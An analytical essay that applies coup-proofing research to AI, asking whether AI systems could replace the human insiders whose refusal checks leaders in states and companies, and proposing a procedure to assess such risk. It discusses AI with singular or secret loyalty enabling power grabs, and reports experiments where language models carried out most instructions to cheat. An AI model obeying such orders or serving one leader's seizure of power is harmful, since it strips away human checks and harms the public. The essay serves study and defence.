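# What coup-proofing research teaches about AI and the concentration of power in organizations

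## Background: how rulers protect themselves from their own insiders

Political scientists use the term "coup-proofing" for what rulers do to stop insiders, such as officers, ministers and security chiefs, from removing them. Rulers promote relatives and old friends, split the armed forces, have officials watch one another and control appointments. These measures cost money and often weaken the state, but rulers accept this because they can't govern alone. They need people to carry the rifles, run the ministries and pass on orders. Advanced AI may change that, because a leader whose AI systems did such work would depend on fewer people. The people a leader depends on are often the main obstacle to a leader who wants unlimited power. Research on coup-proofing is therefore a useful place to start when judging whether a government body or a company could restrain a leader with such systems.

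### Coups, self-coups and entrenchment

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state to seize executive power. In July 2023, for example, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, commander of Niger's presidential guard, overthrew Mohamed Bazoum, the elected president he was supposed to protect. Many researchers use the definition from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011), which is based on a comparison of fourteen earlier studies. Under this definition, a coup attempt must be illegal and overt, come from the military or other elites within the state, and target the chief executive. This excludes revolutions, foreign invasions and mutinies over food. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore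 failed. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall 2016) instead requires plotters to hold power for a month.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472 were realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The conspiracy count is the least reliable because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. Powell and Thyne exclude plots partly for this reason.

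In a self-coup, a leader takes or keeps power beyond what the constitution allows. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea tried this on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and used troops against the opposition-controlled assembly. All 190 members present, including 18 from his own party, voted to end martial law, which lasted only hours. The Constitutional Court unanimously upheld his impeachment the following April, as the German research institute GIGA recounts. Yoon's failure was unusual. John Chin and Joe Wright, in The African Mirror's *What is a self-coup?*, count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945 and find that more than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, included national leaders of every kind and verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022.

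Both counts leave out power grabs that are lawful or gradual. When Bolivia's courts let Evo Morales run again in 2017, Chin and Wright considered it a blow to democracy but not a self-coup, because the procedure was constitutional. Entrenchment is a broader term for a leader's success in becoming hard to remove, by lawful means or otherwise, in a state or a company. A founder whose special shares outvote everyone else's is entrenched, and so is General Tchiani. In 2025 he became transitional president, which extended military rule to at least 2030. His regime has also dissolved the political parties and moved officers with personal ties to him into sensitive posts, according to the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou in *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026).

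On 29 August 2026 soldiers, some of them from the front line against jihadist groups, tried to overthrow the president. The presidential guard, whose commander had removed the previous president, kept this one in office. It retook the air base beside the capital's airport and dozens of mutineers surrendered, according to the news agency dispatch in allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026).

### Quinlivan's five elements

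After a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991, many observers expected the Iraqi army to depose Saddam Hussein, but it never did. In *Coup-Proofing*, the classic study of the subject, Quinlivan (1999) compared Iraq with Syria and Saudi Arabia to find out why such regimes lasted, and identified five elements of coup-proofing that all three shared.

The first method is to rely on special loyalties. Each regime reserved the posts from which someone could launch or stop a coup for a "community of trust", a group bound by family, tribe or sect. It applied looser standards to other posts. In Saudi Arabia the community was the royal family and its allied tribes. The kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, also married relatives of defeated opponents, which let him watch them. In Iraq it was people from Saddam's home town of Tikrit, who held three of the five seats on the council that ruled after the coups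 of 1968. This embarrassed the regime enough that in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe or birthplace. The party's files still recorded tribal ties, and Saddam used them to place people he trusted and sideline those he did not. In Syria two decades of coups and purges drove out one group of officers after another, until by 1970 Alawites, a religious minority of about 12 percent of the population, held nearly all the principal positions. Communities this small cannot fill every post, so the regimes needed other methods too.

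Rulers also set up parallel armed forces so that none can take power alone, a method known as counterbalancing. The second force has to be loyal, properly armed, close to the capital and answerable to the ruler through some channel other than the defence ministry, but it does not have to be able to win a civil war. The Saudis stationed their regular army near the borders and put the larger units of the National Guard, recruited from loyal tribes, between the army and the capital. Iraq's Republican Guard had a single brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980 and later grew to twenty-eight, far more than Saddam's home area of Tikrit could fill. After the Gulf War, Saddam added a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect the regime from the Republican Guard itself.

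Syria's parallel forces led to a crisis after President Hafez al-Assad fell ill in late 1983. He came to suspect that his brother Rifaat, who commanded four brigades known as the Defense Companies, wanted to succeed him, and he moved other parallel units into Damascus. The standoff lasted more than a month in early 1984, until the brothers met in person and Rifaat accepted the president's authority. Assad then sent him abroad and shrank the Defense Companies. If Rifaat had commanded the only parallel force, it could have decided the succession by itself.

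Rulers apply the same logic to surveillance by creating overlapping security agencies. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the sole security chief of Iraq's ruling Baath party, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organization and little political support. The regime then created more agencies and had them watch the army and one another. One of them, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 people, enough to place agents at every level of the armed forces. Syria also had many security services, and only three or four security chiefs had the right to telephone Assad. Quinlivan likens the arrangement to a market with many sellers of security and one buyer. He also points out that a security service, unlike an army, can bring down a ruler by doing nothing.

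The fourth element is expertise in the regular army. Quinlivan argues that training regular officers helps protect the ruler, even though they are the people most able to overthrow him, because skilled officers can calculate the risks of a coup. They will want several times the strength of the parallel force before they move, so they must recruit more units, exchange more messages and draw up more detailed plans, all of which make an informer more likely to find them out. All three states built military academies and staff colleges while trying to break down the officers' loyalty to one another as a body. Quinlivan supports this element with reasoning and cites no plot that officers abandoned because of such risks.

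Rulers need money for these measures. Oil revenue let the Saudi and Iraqi rulers fund second armies and subsidize whole tribes without relying on taxpayers. Syria had less oil and relied on aid from other Arab states and on favours such as import licences. Its security officials also profited from smuggling across the Lebanese border, which gave them another reason to protect their positions.

Coup-proofing also weakened armies. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt gave its new Soviet T-62 tanks to the brigades that would lead the attack. Syria gave its T-62s to the Republican Guards and two divisions held in reserve, so the troops who made the surprise attack had older equipment. In 1990 Iraq's chief of staff, by his own account, did not know that the Republican Guard was invading Kuwait.

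More recent research lists nearly the same methods but finds that they have different effects. An army that won't overthrow a ruler may still refuse to defend him against a popular uprising. *Coup-proofing in the Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) Region* (Lutterbeck, 2021) examines how armies behaved in the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010. Family and sectarian ties were the most effective at keeping armies loyal, as in Syria, where the army put down the protests by force. In Tunisia and Egypt, where rulers had relied on material benefits or counterbalancing, soldiers refused to suppress the crowds and the presidents fell.

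### How far coups declined in Syria and Iraq

Quinlivan reports fifty-five attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. He counts fifteen successful coups in Syria alone between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. Syria had no more successful coups after Assad's bloodless takeover in November 1970, and Assad was still president when Quinlivan wrote. Quinlivan gives no total for Iraq, but he notes that the strategist Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups, published in the late 1960s, treated Iraq and Syria as two of the most coup-prone states in the world. The Baath party took power in Baghdad with two coups in July 1968 and survived Kzar's attempt in 1973. Saddam became president in 1979 and was still in power twenty years later.

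Quinlivan's figure of fifteen coups in Syria is doubtful and probably includes failed attempts. Al Majalla's *This day in history* lists nine successful coups and nine failures. *Political Factions of the Syrian Military* (2022) gives five successes and one failure for 1949 to 1954, then nine attempts after 1958, some of which failed. The later lack of successful coups is better established. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), which rechecked Powell and Thyne's cases, lists 78 successful coups in autocracies from 1970 to 2006. The only Syrian one is Assad's own, and none took place in Iraq or Saudi Arabia. Saddam lost power in April 2003 to an American and British invasion, and the Assad family lost it in December 2024, when rebels took Damascus.

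It is harder to say how much of the decline in coups was due to coup-proofing. Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) observe in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* that coups became rarer across the region by the 1970s, but they warn that the international press often misses failed coups and plots. Quinlivan mentions other causes, including the poor record of military governments and the prestige officers lost through defeat. He also chose three regimes that had survived, so his study cannot show how many rulers used the same methods and fell. His cases are better evidence of how the methods work than of how much protection they give.

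### Two senses of "coup-proof"

Quinlivan calls a regime coup-proof when its insiders cannot remove the ruler. In a nearly opposite sense, a constitution is coup-proof when no usurper, not even the ruler, can overturn it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar use this second sense in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), where they urge governments to coup-proof any plan for a single centralized AI project.

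A measure that serves the ruler can harm the constitution. A guard that answers only to the president protects the president from ambitious generals, but it also gives the president the means to close parliament. Chin and Wright find that most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect. If Yoon had spent years filling his party and the army with people who owed him everything, the vote against him might have gone differently. The assessment that follows is meant to protect the constitution, or a company's equivalent, from any usurper, so Quinlivan's elements count as warning signs whenever a leader uses them against the people who are supposed to hold that leader in check.

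### What carries over to a company

A chief executive, like a ruler, acts through subordinates. The executive can hire them for personal loyalty, split a project so that no team sees all of it, and monitor their messages. Forethought argues that executives at an AI company could also demand unmonitored access to the strongest models and steer computing power to their own projects. That argument is based on the authority executives already have and on hypothetical scenarios, so it is weaker than the evidence on states.

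The comparison between companies and dictatorships fails in several ways. A company is subject to courts and regulators, while nobody inside Iraq had authority over Saddam. An engineer who objects can resign and work elsewhere, but Iraq's secret policemen had done things that left them no way to change sides. A company has no army, so an executive whom the board dismisses cannot stay in power by force. The dismissal is also normally lawful, so it is not a coup, and the success rates of coups do not apply to boardroom votes.

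AI could narrow some of these gaps. Resignations hurt a company less if AI can do the work of the people who leave. Regulators may lack the skill to judge what a company has built. A company that supplies an army with autonomous weapons is also closer to armed force than most businesses are.

### The claim under test

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar claim that AI workers could replace the people whose cooperation leaders need. They note that even dictators have had to rely on soldiers, officials and a working population, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. AI could weaken that check if it openly obeys one leader (singular loyalty), if it is secretly loyal to someone (secret loyalty), or if a few people have far stronger AI than anyone else (exclusive access). The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development,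 planning and cyber offence, which was well beyond the systems available when Forethought published it in April 2025. It does not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. They do not treat the outcome as inevitable. They expect pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in government and the military, but doubt that it will always succeed.

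If the claim is right, a leader who could have obedience built into machines would have less need for the methods on Quinlivan's list. Kinship, informers, rival guards and subsidies are all ways of getting obedience from people who might withhold it. The leader would still depend on whoever trains, supplies and secures the machines. A sole supplier of AI might hold a position like Nazim Kzar's in Baghdad in 1973.

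The assessment starts with a count of the people a leader cannot do without, because the fewer there are, the more the other checks matter. The next steps cover how those people gain and lose their posts, whether divided forces restrain the leader or only the leader's rivals, who monitors whom, and who can appoint and remove the leader. The last steps are to establish whose orders the AI systems follow and to choose checks that a leader cannot remove alone. An invented AI company then serves as a test of the whole procedure.

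## Count the people a leader cannot do without

The number of people a leader needs depends on what the leader is trying to do. Ibn Saud retook Riyadh with about sixty men, as Quinlivan recounts, but he needed whole tribes to conquer and hold the rest of Arabia. An assessor should therefore count separately for each act that a court or board would want to prevent, such as sending troops into the capital or retraining an AI model to follow different orders. An act's smallest sufficient group is the fewest people who can carry it out together.

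An organization's written rules are a poor guide to this number. Suppose a company requires eight people to sign off before anyone retrains its main model, but two of the eight are administrators who together hold every permission the work requires. The smallest sufficient group is two. The other six can object, and may get the administrators dismissed afterwards, but they can't prevent the retraining.

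### Why rulers need supporters

The best-known account of this dependence is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader or could become one of the leader's backers. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in office. This coalition may be around half the voters in a democracy or a few dozen officers in a military regime.

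A simplified version of the theory shows why small coalitions tend to be loyal. Let S be the size of the selectorate, W the size of the winning coalition and R the money the leader can hand out. Each supporter receives R/W. A challenger can promise a supporter anything to desert, but once in power may rebuild the coalition from the whole selectorate. If everyone has the same chance, W/S, of a place in the new coalition, a deserter can expect W/S × R/W = R/S in the long run. Staying is therefore worth S/W times as much as leaving. In a selectorate of 10,000, staying is worth 100 times as much as leaving if the coalition has 100 members, but only twice as much if it has 5,000. Large coalitions also make private rewards expensive, so their leaders spend more on things that benefit everyone, such as roads and courts.

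AI could shift both numbers in the leader's favour. If machines do the work of some supporters, W falls, and the remaining supporters become easier to replace because a machine can do their work too. The exception is a specialist whom neither a machine nor another person can replace. If only three people know how to retrain a model and the leader needs all three, the pool of candidates is no larger than the coalition, and each of them can demand a lot in return for staying.

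Leaders also change these numbers deliberately. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalize when ordinary citizens are the greater threat and concentrate power when insiders are. To test this, they first estimated each leader's risk of revolution or coup, partly from the leader's health. Because leaders may respond to threats that never materialize, an assessor should repeat the count after any large reorganization, even if nobody has tried to remove the leader.

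Dictators have good reason to fear insiders. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) uses data on dictators who served between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds of them lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of that group, or a little under half of all the dictators in the data. Because these rulers depended on people for almost everything, the figures show how strong the human check used to be but not how much of it would survive automation.

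Insiders who want to remove a ruler have to agree on when to act. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), treats a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid fighting the rest of the army and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Undecided officers tend to join whichever side looks certain to win, so a small group can prevail if everyone else believes it already has.

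If Singh is right, a head count can mislead. Officers who expect automated units to always obey the leader may give up at once, even if those units are a small part of the force, but they may hold out if they know that someone other than the leader can switch the units off. An assessor should therefore count the people who run the units and also ask insiders what they expect the units to do.

### How many guards a trusted group can supply

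Quinlivan calculated whether a ruler's own community could supply enough men to control a country. Alawites made up 12 percent of Syrians, or 120 in every 1,000. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of the population, so if every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, there would be 120 × 0.114 = 13.7 guards for every 1,000 Syrians. Adding men in their forties raises the figure to 18.4. Ordinary policing in the United States takes slightly more than 2 uniformed officers per 1,000 people, while a conflict like the one in Ulster may take as many as 20. Alawites alone could therefore have policed Syria in peacetime, but not during a conflict on the scale of Ulster's.

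If machines do a share *a* of the security forces' work, the country needs 20(1 − *a*) human guards per 1,000 people instead of 20. A community that can supply *g* guards per 1,000 is large enough when *a* is at least 1 − *g*/20. For the Alawites, that minimum share is 1 − 13.7/20, or about 32 percent. Saddam's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, made up 0.1 percent of Iraqis, and men aged 20 to 39 were 13.9 percent of the population, so the tribe could supply 0.14 guards per 1,000 and would need machines to do about 99 percent of the work.

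The table extends the calculation to two more communities, using Quinlivan's figures. The last column shows the result if half of the eligible men refuse, are unfit or have other jobs.

| Community | Share of population | Men aged 20–39 per 1,000 people | Work machines must do | The same, if half the men serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunni Arabs, Iraq | 20% | 27.8 | none | 31% |
| Alawites, Syria | 12% | 13.7 | 32% | 66% |
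| Al-Saud family, Saudi Arabia | 0.2% | 0.29 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Al-Bu Nasir tribe, Iraq | 0.1% | 0.14 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The last few percentage points of automation greatly change the kind of group a ruler can rely on. In a country of 20 million, 20 guards per 1,000 people means 400,000 guards. With 90 percent automation, the ruler still needs 40,000, who would have to come from a sizeable community with its own factions and interests. With 99.3 percent, the ruler needs 2,800, and a single tribe might be enough to supply them.

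The calculation puts every eligible man into the security forces, leaving nobody to run ministries or fight a foreign army. Quinlivan separately estimates that a community needs more than 70,000 members to fill the lower ranks of one 10,000-man division, so rulers who want large armies have to recruit from nearly everyone. His population figures are rough because Iraq had published no census since 1977. The calculation also counts kin as loyal, although Rifaat al-Assad's brigades became a threat to his own brother.

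The formula has further weaknesses when machines do some of the guarding. It treats all of a guard's work as equal, but watching a camera is probably easier to automate than searching a house, and the tasks left to people may be the ones where a refusal matters most. It also leaves out the people who build and maintain the machines, the possibility that opponents have machines too, and whether human or machine guards would obey.

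### Whether people and AI agents refuse dishonest instructions

The best experimental evidence on obedience concerns small-scale cheating. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in four studies. Most used a die-roll task in which participants see a die and report the number, earning one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six, so they can earn more by reporting a higher number than the die showed.

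In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or machine to report die rolls on their behalf. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and had a financial incentive to follow the instructions. The machine agents were language models, first GPT-4 and later GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When told to be honest, people and models nearly always complied. When told to cheat fully by reporting a six every time, about half of the human agents refused, even though it cost them money. Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent of these requests and the other three models with 98 percent. Köbis and colleagues also gave people the instructions written for machines, and machines the ones written for people, and found the same difference.

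The fourth study used a tax-reporting task instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their earnings and owed a 35 percent tax on them, which went to the Red Cross. The human agents were 869 people. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task.

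Warnings reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't end it. Köbis and colleagues tried a general reminder about honesty, a reminder specific to the task and an outright prohibition, placing each either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 responded well to all six combinations in the die-roll task. The other three models went on cheating in most cases unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's request. That position was also the most effective in the tax task, but it is awkward for a safeguard against a leader, because the leader writes the request.

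People also cheated more when they didn't have to spell out what they wanted. In the first two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, about 95 percent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Among those who delegated the task to a simple program, about 75 percent were honest when they had to write explicit rules, and about 50 percent when they chose example data to train it. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose full accuracy. A leader who can give a machine a goal may never have to issue an order that a court could later find unlawful.

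These results are at most suggestive of how troops and officials would behave. Participants could earn no more than sixty cents from ten rolls, and nobody faced prison for refusing or was asked to hurt anyone. Soldiers may obey more readily than volunteers in an online study because the penalties for refusal are severe, or less readily because the orders are worse. The models are also old, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems, which may refuse more or less often.

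The experiments show why human reluctance is a weaker check than it looks. If 25 to 40 percent of people will carry out a dishonest instruction, a leader who needs only a few and can choose among many candidates will probably find them. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent based on its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Refusals protect an organization mainly when the leader needs many people, because at least one is then more likely to refuse, or when the leader can't quickly replace those who refuse.

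### How much of the work AI already does at one developer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own work it has automated. Claude wrote 90 percent of its own code, according to LeMagIT's account of the company's stock-market filing, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The figure had been 80 percent in June, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the third quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average, according to a report on the amended filing by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

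In September Anthropic began to publish a measure of how much AI decides what to build, as distinct from how much code it writes. The measure separates work on which AI collaborates with people from work that AI leads by making the more consequential decisions (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by this measure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

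Anthropic found similar evidence in an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, The Next Web reports.

These percentages don't measure the *a* in the calculation about guards. A company whose AI writes 90 percent of the code doesn't necessarily need 90 percent fewer engineers, because it may use the same staff to build far more. Overall progress has also sped up much less than the writing of code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside in October and found that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026).

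Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, helps to explain the difference. If a task takes up a share *s* of a process and becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. If coding became 45 times faster, nothing else changed, and the whole process became twice as fast, then *s* is about 0.51, meaning coding took up only about half of the original process. This is a rough estimate, since more code isn't always more progress and the two comparisons start from different years. But the formula shows how slower work comes to limit the overall speed. At Anthropic, people do some of that slower work, and The Next Web describes human code review as the new bottleneck.

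A bottleneck doesn't always check a leader's power. A company accepts the delay of code review because it wants its code to work, but a leader who cared more about speed or secrecy could tell staff to skip the review. Reviewers belong in the smallest sufficient group only if the computer systems can't run code without their approval.

Outsiders can verify only part of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic expects faster change and considers a drastic acceleration "imminent", according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). A count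 of indispensable people at such a company could be out of date within months.

### Whether dependence moves to the people who run the machines

Leaders who use AI still depend on other people, though not the same ones as before. Someone has to train the models, supply the electricity, guard the systems against intruders and repair what breaks. Anthropic's engineers, for example, write less code than before, but the company has taken on enormous infrastructure commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. LeMagIT lists these commitments among the risks to the company's stability. Wheatley reports that Anthropic also calls computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, so outsiders may be able to track a leader's chips more easily than the leader's intentions.

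The groups a leader needs to build and run an AI system differ greatly in how fast they can stop the leader. An administrator who controls access to the system can lock it within minutes. A power company can cut the supply almost as quickly, unless the site has its own generators. If repair crews refuse to work, the effect is felt only as equipment fails. If the people who train a model walk out, the existing model keeps working and the leader loses only the next one. A chip supplier has even less immediate influence because the chips already delivered keep running.

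Timing matters because a self-coup can collapse within hours, as Yoon's did in South Korea. A supplier who would need a year to cripple a government could not help stop a coup in that time, but could matter a great deal to a leader who planned to rule for a decade. An assessor should therefore record how long each group's refusal would take to have an effect and compare that with the time the leader would need.

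AI may also take over some of these jobs. Claude's work leading research at Anthropic includes training models, so the number of people there who can delay the next model may already be falling. But the company's figures cover code and research, and they aren't evidence that machines can repair an electrical transformer or replace a failed cooling pump.

A small group of indispensable people can have as much power over a leader as a large one. The leader can watch three administrators more closely than 400 officers and pay each of them far more. But three people can reach an agreement more easily than 400, which removes much of the coordination problem that Singh describes. Each may also know that the leader cannot replace them.

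Political scientists have studied a similar problem, the guardianship dilemma, in which forces strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to remove or abandon him. An AI system that reliably obeyed one leader would have no ambitions for the leader to fear, but the leader would still have to worry about anyone able to change its instructions. Few leaders could check those instructions themselves, so they would depend on technicians who, like a palace guard, could turn against them.

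Whether such technicians would use their power is a separate question. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* tries to explain why armies stand aside during uprisings, as they did in Tunisia and Egypt. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the old ruler. The same reasoning applies to many engineers and power-plant operators, who would risk little by standing aside because the next leader will need them too.

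According to Paine, however, even a competent army will stay loyal if the ruler's opponents are radical enough to threaten everyone in the regime. Technicians could be in a similar position if they had helped with a leader's crimes or stood to lose their wealth if the leader fell. An assessor should ask what would happen to each indispensable person if the leader fell, because someone who expects to lose everything is unlikely to refuse.

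R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev question the dilemma itself in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015). In their formal model, officers who overthrow a government must then face the state's enemies themselves, so a serious foreign threat makes a coup less attractive, even though the ruler has to build a stronger army to meet it. Officers are more likely to be disloyal when they and the ruler disagree about how serious the threat is, because they may then have less reason to stay loyal than the ruler thinks.

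If the model holds for technicians, those who believe a foreign rival is about to overtake their country may keep a leader's systems running even if they object to the leader's conduct, because a shutdown would expose them to the rival too. A leader would then gain from exaggerating the danger, so a board or parliament would need its own information about it. Neither McMahon and Slantchev nor Paine studied AI companies, so these are predictions to test against how actual staff behave.

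A leader with advanced AI would still need some people, but those people would not necessarily restrain the leader. To do so, they would have to know what the leader was doing, be able to stop it in time, and be able to withstand the consequences of refusing.

For each dangerous act, an assessor can list the tasks involved and the people who can perform each one, then find the smallest group that covers every task. The assessor can then repeat the count, assuming that AI performs every task the organization's systems would allow. If the number falls from eight to two, the organization can divide the permissions so that no two people hold them all, and can require human approval that the software enforces. The assessor should also find out who chose the people on the list, because people who owe their posts to the leader may not act independently.

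## Check how people are selected, promoted and purged

A rule that eight people must approve an act offers little protection if the leader can choose all eight. Leaders can screen for loyalty when they recruit, promote, transfer and dismiss people. Most of these decisions leave a trace in personnel records, so an assessor can study them without guessing what anyone privately thinks.

### From recruitment to purge

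Rulers often recruit first from a group they already trust, as Saddam did with his kin from Tikrit. Political scientists call it ethnic stacking when a ruler fills the officer corps with members of one ethnic group. The process is dangerous while under way, because officers from other groups can see their careers ending and still command troops. In *The Ethnic Army and the State* (2016), Kristen Harkness studied military recruitment in Africa after independence and found that leaders who tried to build armies from their own ethnic group roughly quadrupled the risk of a first coup attempt. Dismantling such an army can also provoke a coup, because its officers then have the most to lose.

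Shutting a group out of government may also replace one kind of violence with another. In *The Enemy Within* (2011), Philip Roessler combined data on which ethnic groups held power in sub-Saharan Africa with data on the ethnicity of coup plotters and rebels. Excluded groups were less likely to attempt a coup, since they no longer had people close to the president, but more likely to start a civil war. Roessler argues that rulers accept this trade-off because a coup is the more immediate threat. The comparison can't fully separate cause from effect, since rulers may exclude groups they already expect to rebel. Companies face a milder version of this when the people they push out found a competitor.

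Rotating officials stops them from building a personal following and lets a ruler put the most trusted people where they matter most. In *The Strategic Shuffle* (2017), Mai Hassan examined about 8,000 local security appointments in Kenya in the 1990s. The president sent officers from his own ethnic group to areas where the election was close and kept officers from the opposition's groups away from them. An organization's rotation can therefore look routine overall but be selective in the few places that decide an outcome.

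Purges are riskier, because people who expect to lose their posts may try to oust the leader first. Jun Koga Sudduth finds in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2017) that dictators purge when the risk of a coup is temporarily low, for example soon after taking power in a coup themselves. If she is right, a large purge often means that insiders had already lost much of their power to resist.

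### Why rulers fear able subordinates

Rulers often have to give up some competence to get loyalty, because able subordinates are more dangerous to them. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) contains what the political scientist Gehlbach calls the first model of this loyalty–competence trade-off. In the model, a plotter tries to bribe the ruler's chief adviser, or vizier. A competent vizier is better at judging whether the plot will succeed, so he knows when he would gain by betraying the ruler.

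To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the adviser's post is worth 10 to him and a plotter offers him 20 if the plot succeeds. Half of all plots are strong and succeed 80 percent of the time with his help, while the rest are weak and succeed 10 percent of the time. If he joins a plot that fails, he gets nothing. If he reports a plot, it always fails and he keeps his post.

An able adviser joins a strong plot because he expects 0.8 × 20 = 16 from joining, more than the 10 he gets from reporting it. He reports a weak plot because he expects only 0.1 × 20 = 2 from joining. A mediocre adviser can't tell strong plots from weak ones, so he expects 0.45 × 20 = 9 from joining any plot and reports them all. The ruler survives every plot with the mediocre adviser but only 60 percent of them with the able one.

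The able adviser is also better at the rest of the job. Suppose holding power is worth 150 to the ruler with the able adviser and 100 with the mediocre one. A ruler who is certain to face a plot can expect 0.6 × 150 = 90 from the able adviser, so he should choose the mediocre one. If the chance of a plot is only one in two, the able adviser is worth 0.8 × 150 = 120, and the ruler should choose him instead. The two advisers are worth the same when the chance is five in six. Egorov and Sonin likewise conclude that weak and vulnerable rulers are the most likely to choose mediocre advisers.

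The threat of harsh punishment does less to keep an able adviser loyal when a plot is likely to succeed. In the example, a penalty of more than 30 for joining a failed plot would keep him loyal. If strong plots succeeded 95 percent of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 180, because he would be unlikely to suffer it.

Able officials, like the competent armies that Paine describes, also have less to lose when a ruler falls. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) presents a formal model in which an official who loses his job may find work under the next ruler. Suppose a post is worth 10, and a new ruler would have a 60 percent chance of rehiring an able official and a 10 percent chance of rehiring a mediocre one. If the ruler falls, the able official loses 4 on average and the mediocre one loses 9. Raising the ruler's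 chance of survival by 50 percentage points would therefore be worth 2 to the able official and 4.5 to the mediocre one. If defending the ruler carries a risk equivalent to losing 3, only the mediocre official will do it.

The model predicts that dictators who value economic performance will hire more competent people and lose power sooner. It also predicts that dictators who care more about the future will hire incompetent people more often, so a long reign does not necessarily mean a better-run economy.

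Both models leave out a good deal. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times article by one of the vizier model's creators, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea but is often impractical for precise forecasts. The model also centers on an adviser who helps someone else's plot. Gehlbach and two co-authors are working on a model in which the subordinate can try to take the ruler's place himself.

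### Who joined Argentina's secret police

The most direct evidence on mediocre enforcers comes from Argentina's last dictatorship. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel traced all 4,287 army officers in the military academy's graduating cohorts from 1947 to 1975. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the unit at the centre of the regime's surveillance, kidnappings and killings, between 1975 and 1983. Scharpf and Gläßel compared each officer's class rank with his later service, allowing for differences such as army branch, age and home province.

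An average infantry officer who graduated at the top of his class had a 2.5 percent chance of serving in the battalion, compared with 9 percent for one who graduated at the bottom. Class rank was still a weak predictor for any individual, since about nine in ten of the lowest-ranked officers never joined.

Scharpf and Gläßel attribute the pattern to career pressure. The army forced officers to retire if it repeatedly passed them over for promotion, and those who had graduated low in their class rarely got the advanced training that led to higher ranks. Officers could ask to serve in the battalion, where the work was unpleasant enough to deter officers with better prospects. Many who served there gained access to the Higher War School and then returned to regular units or the general staff.

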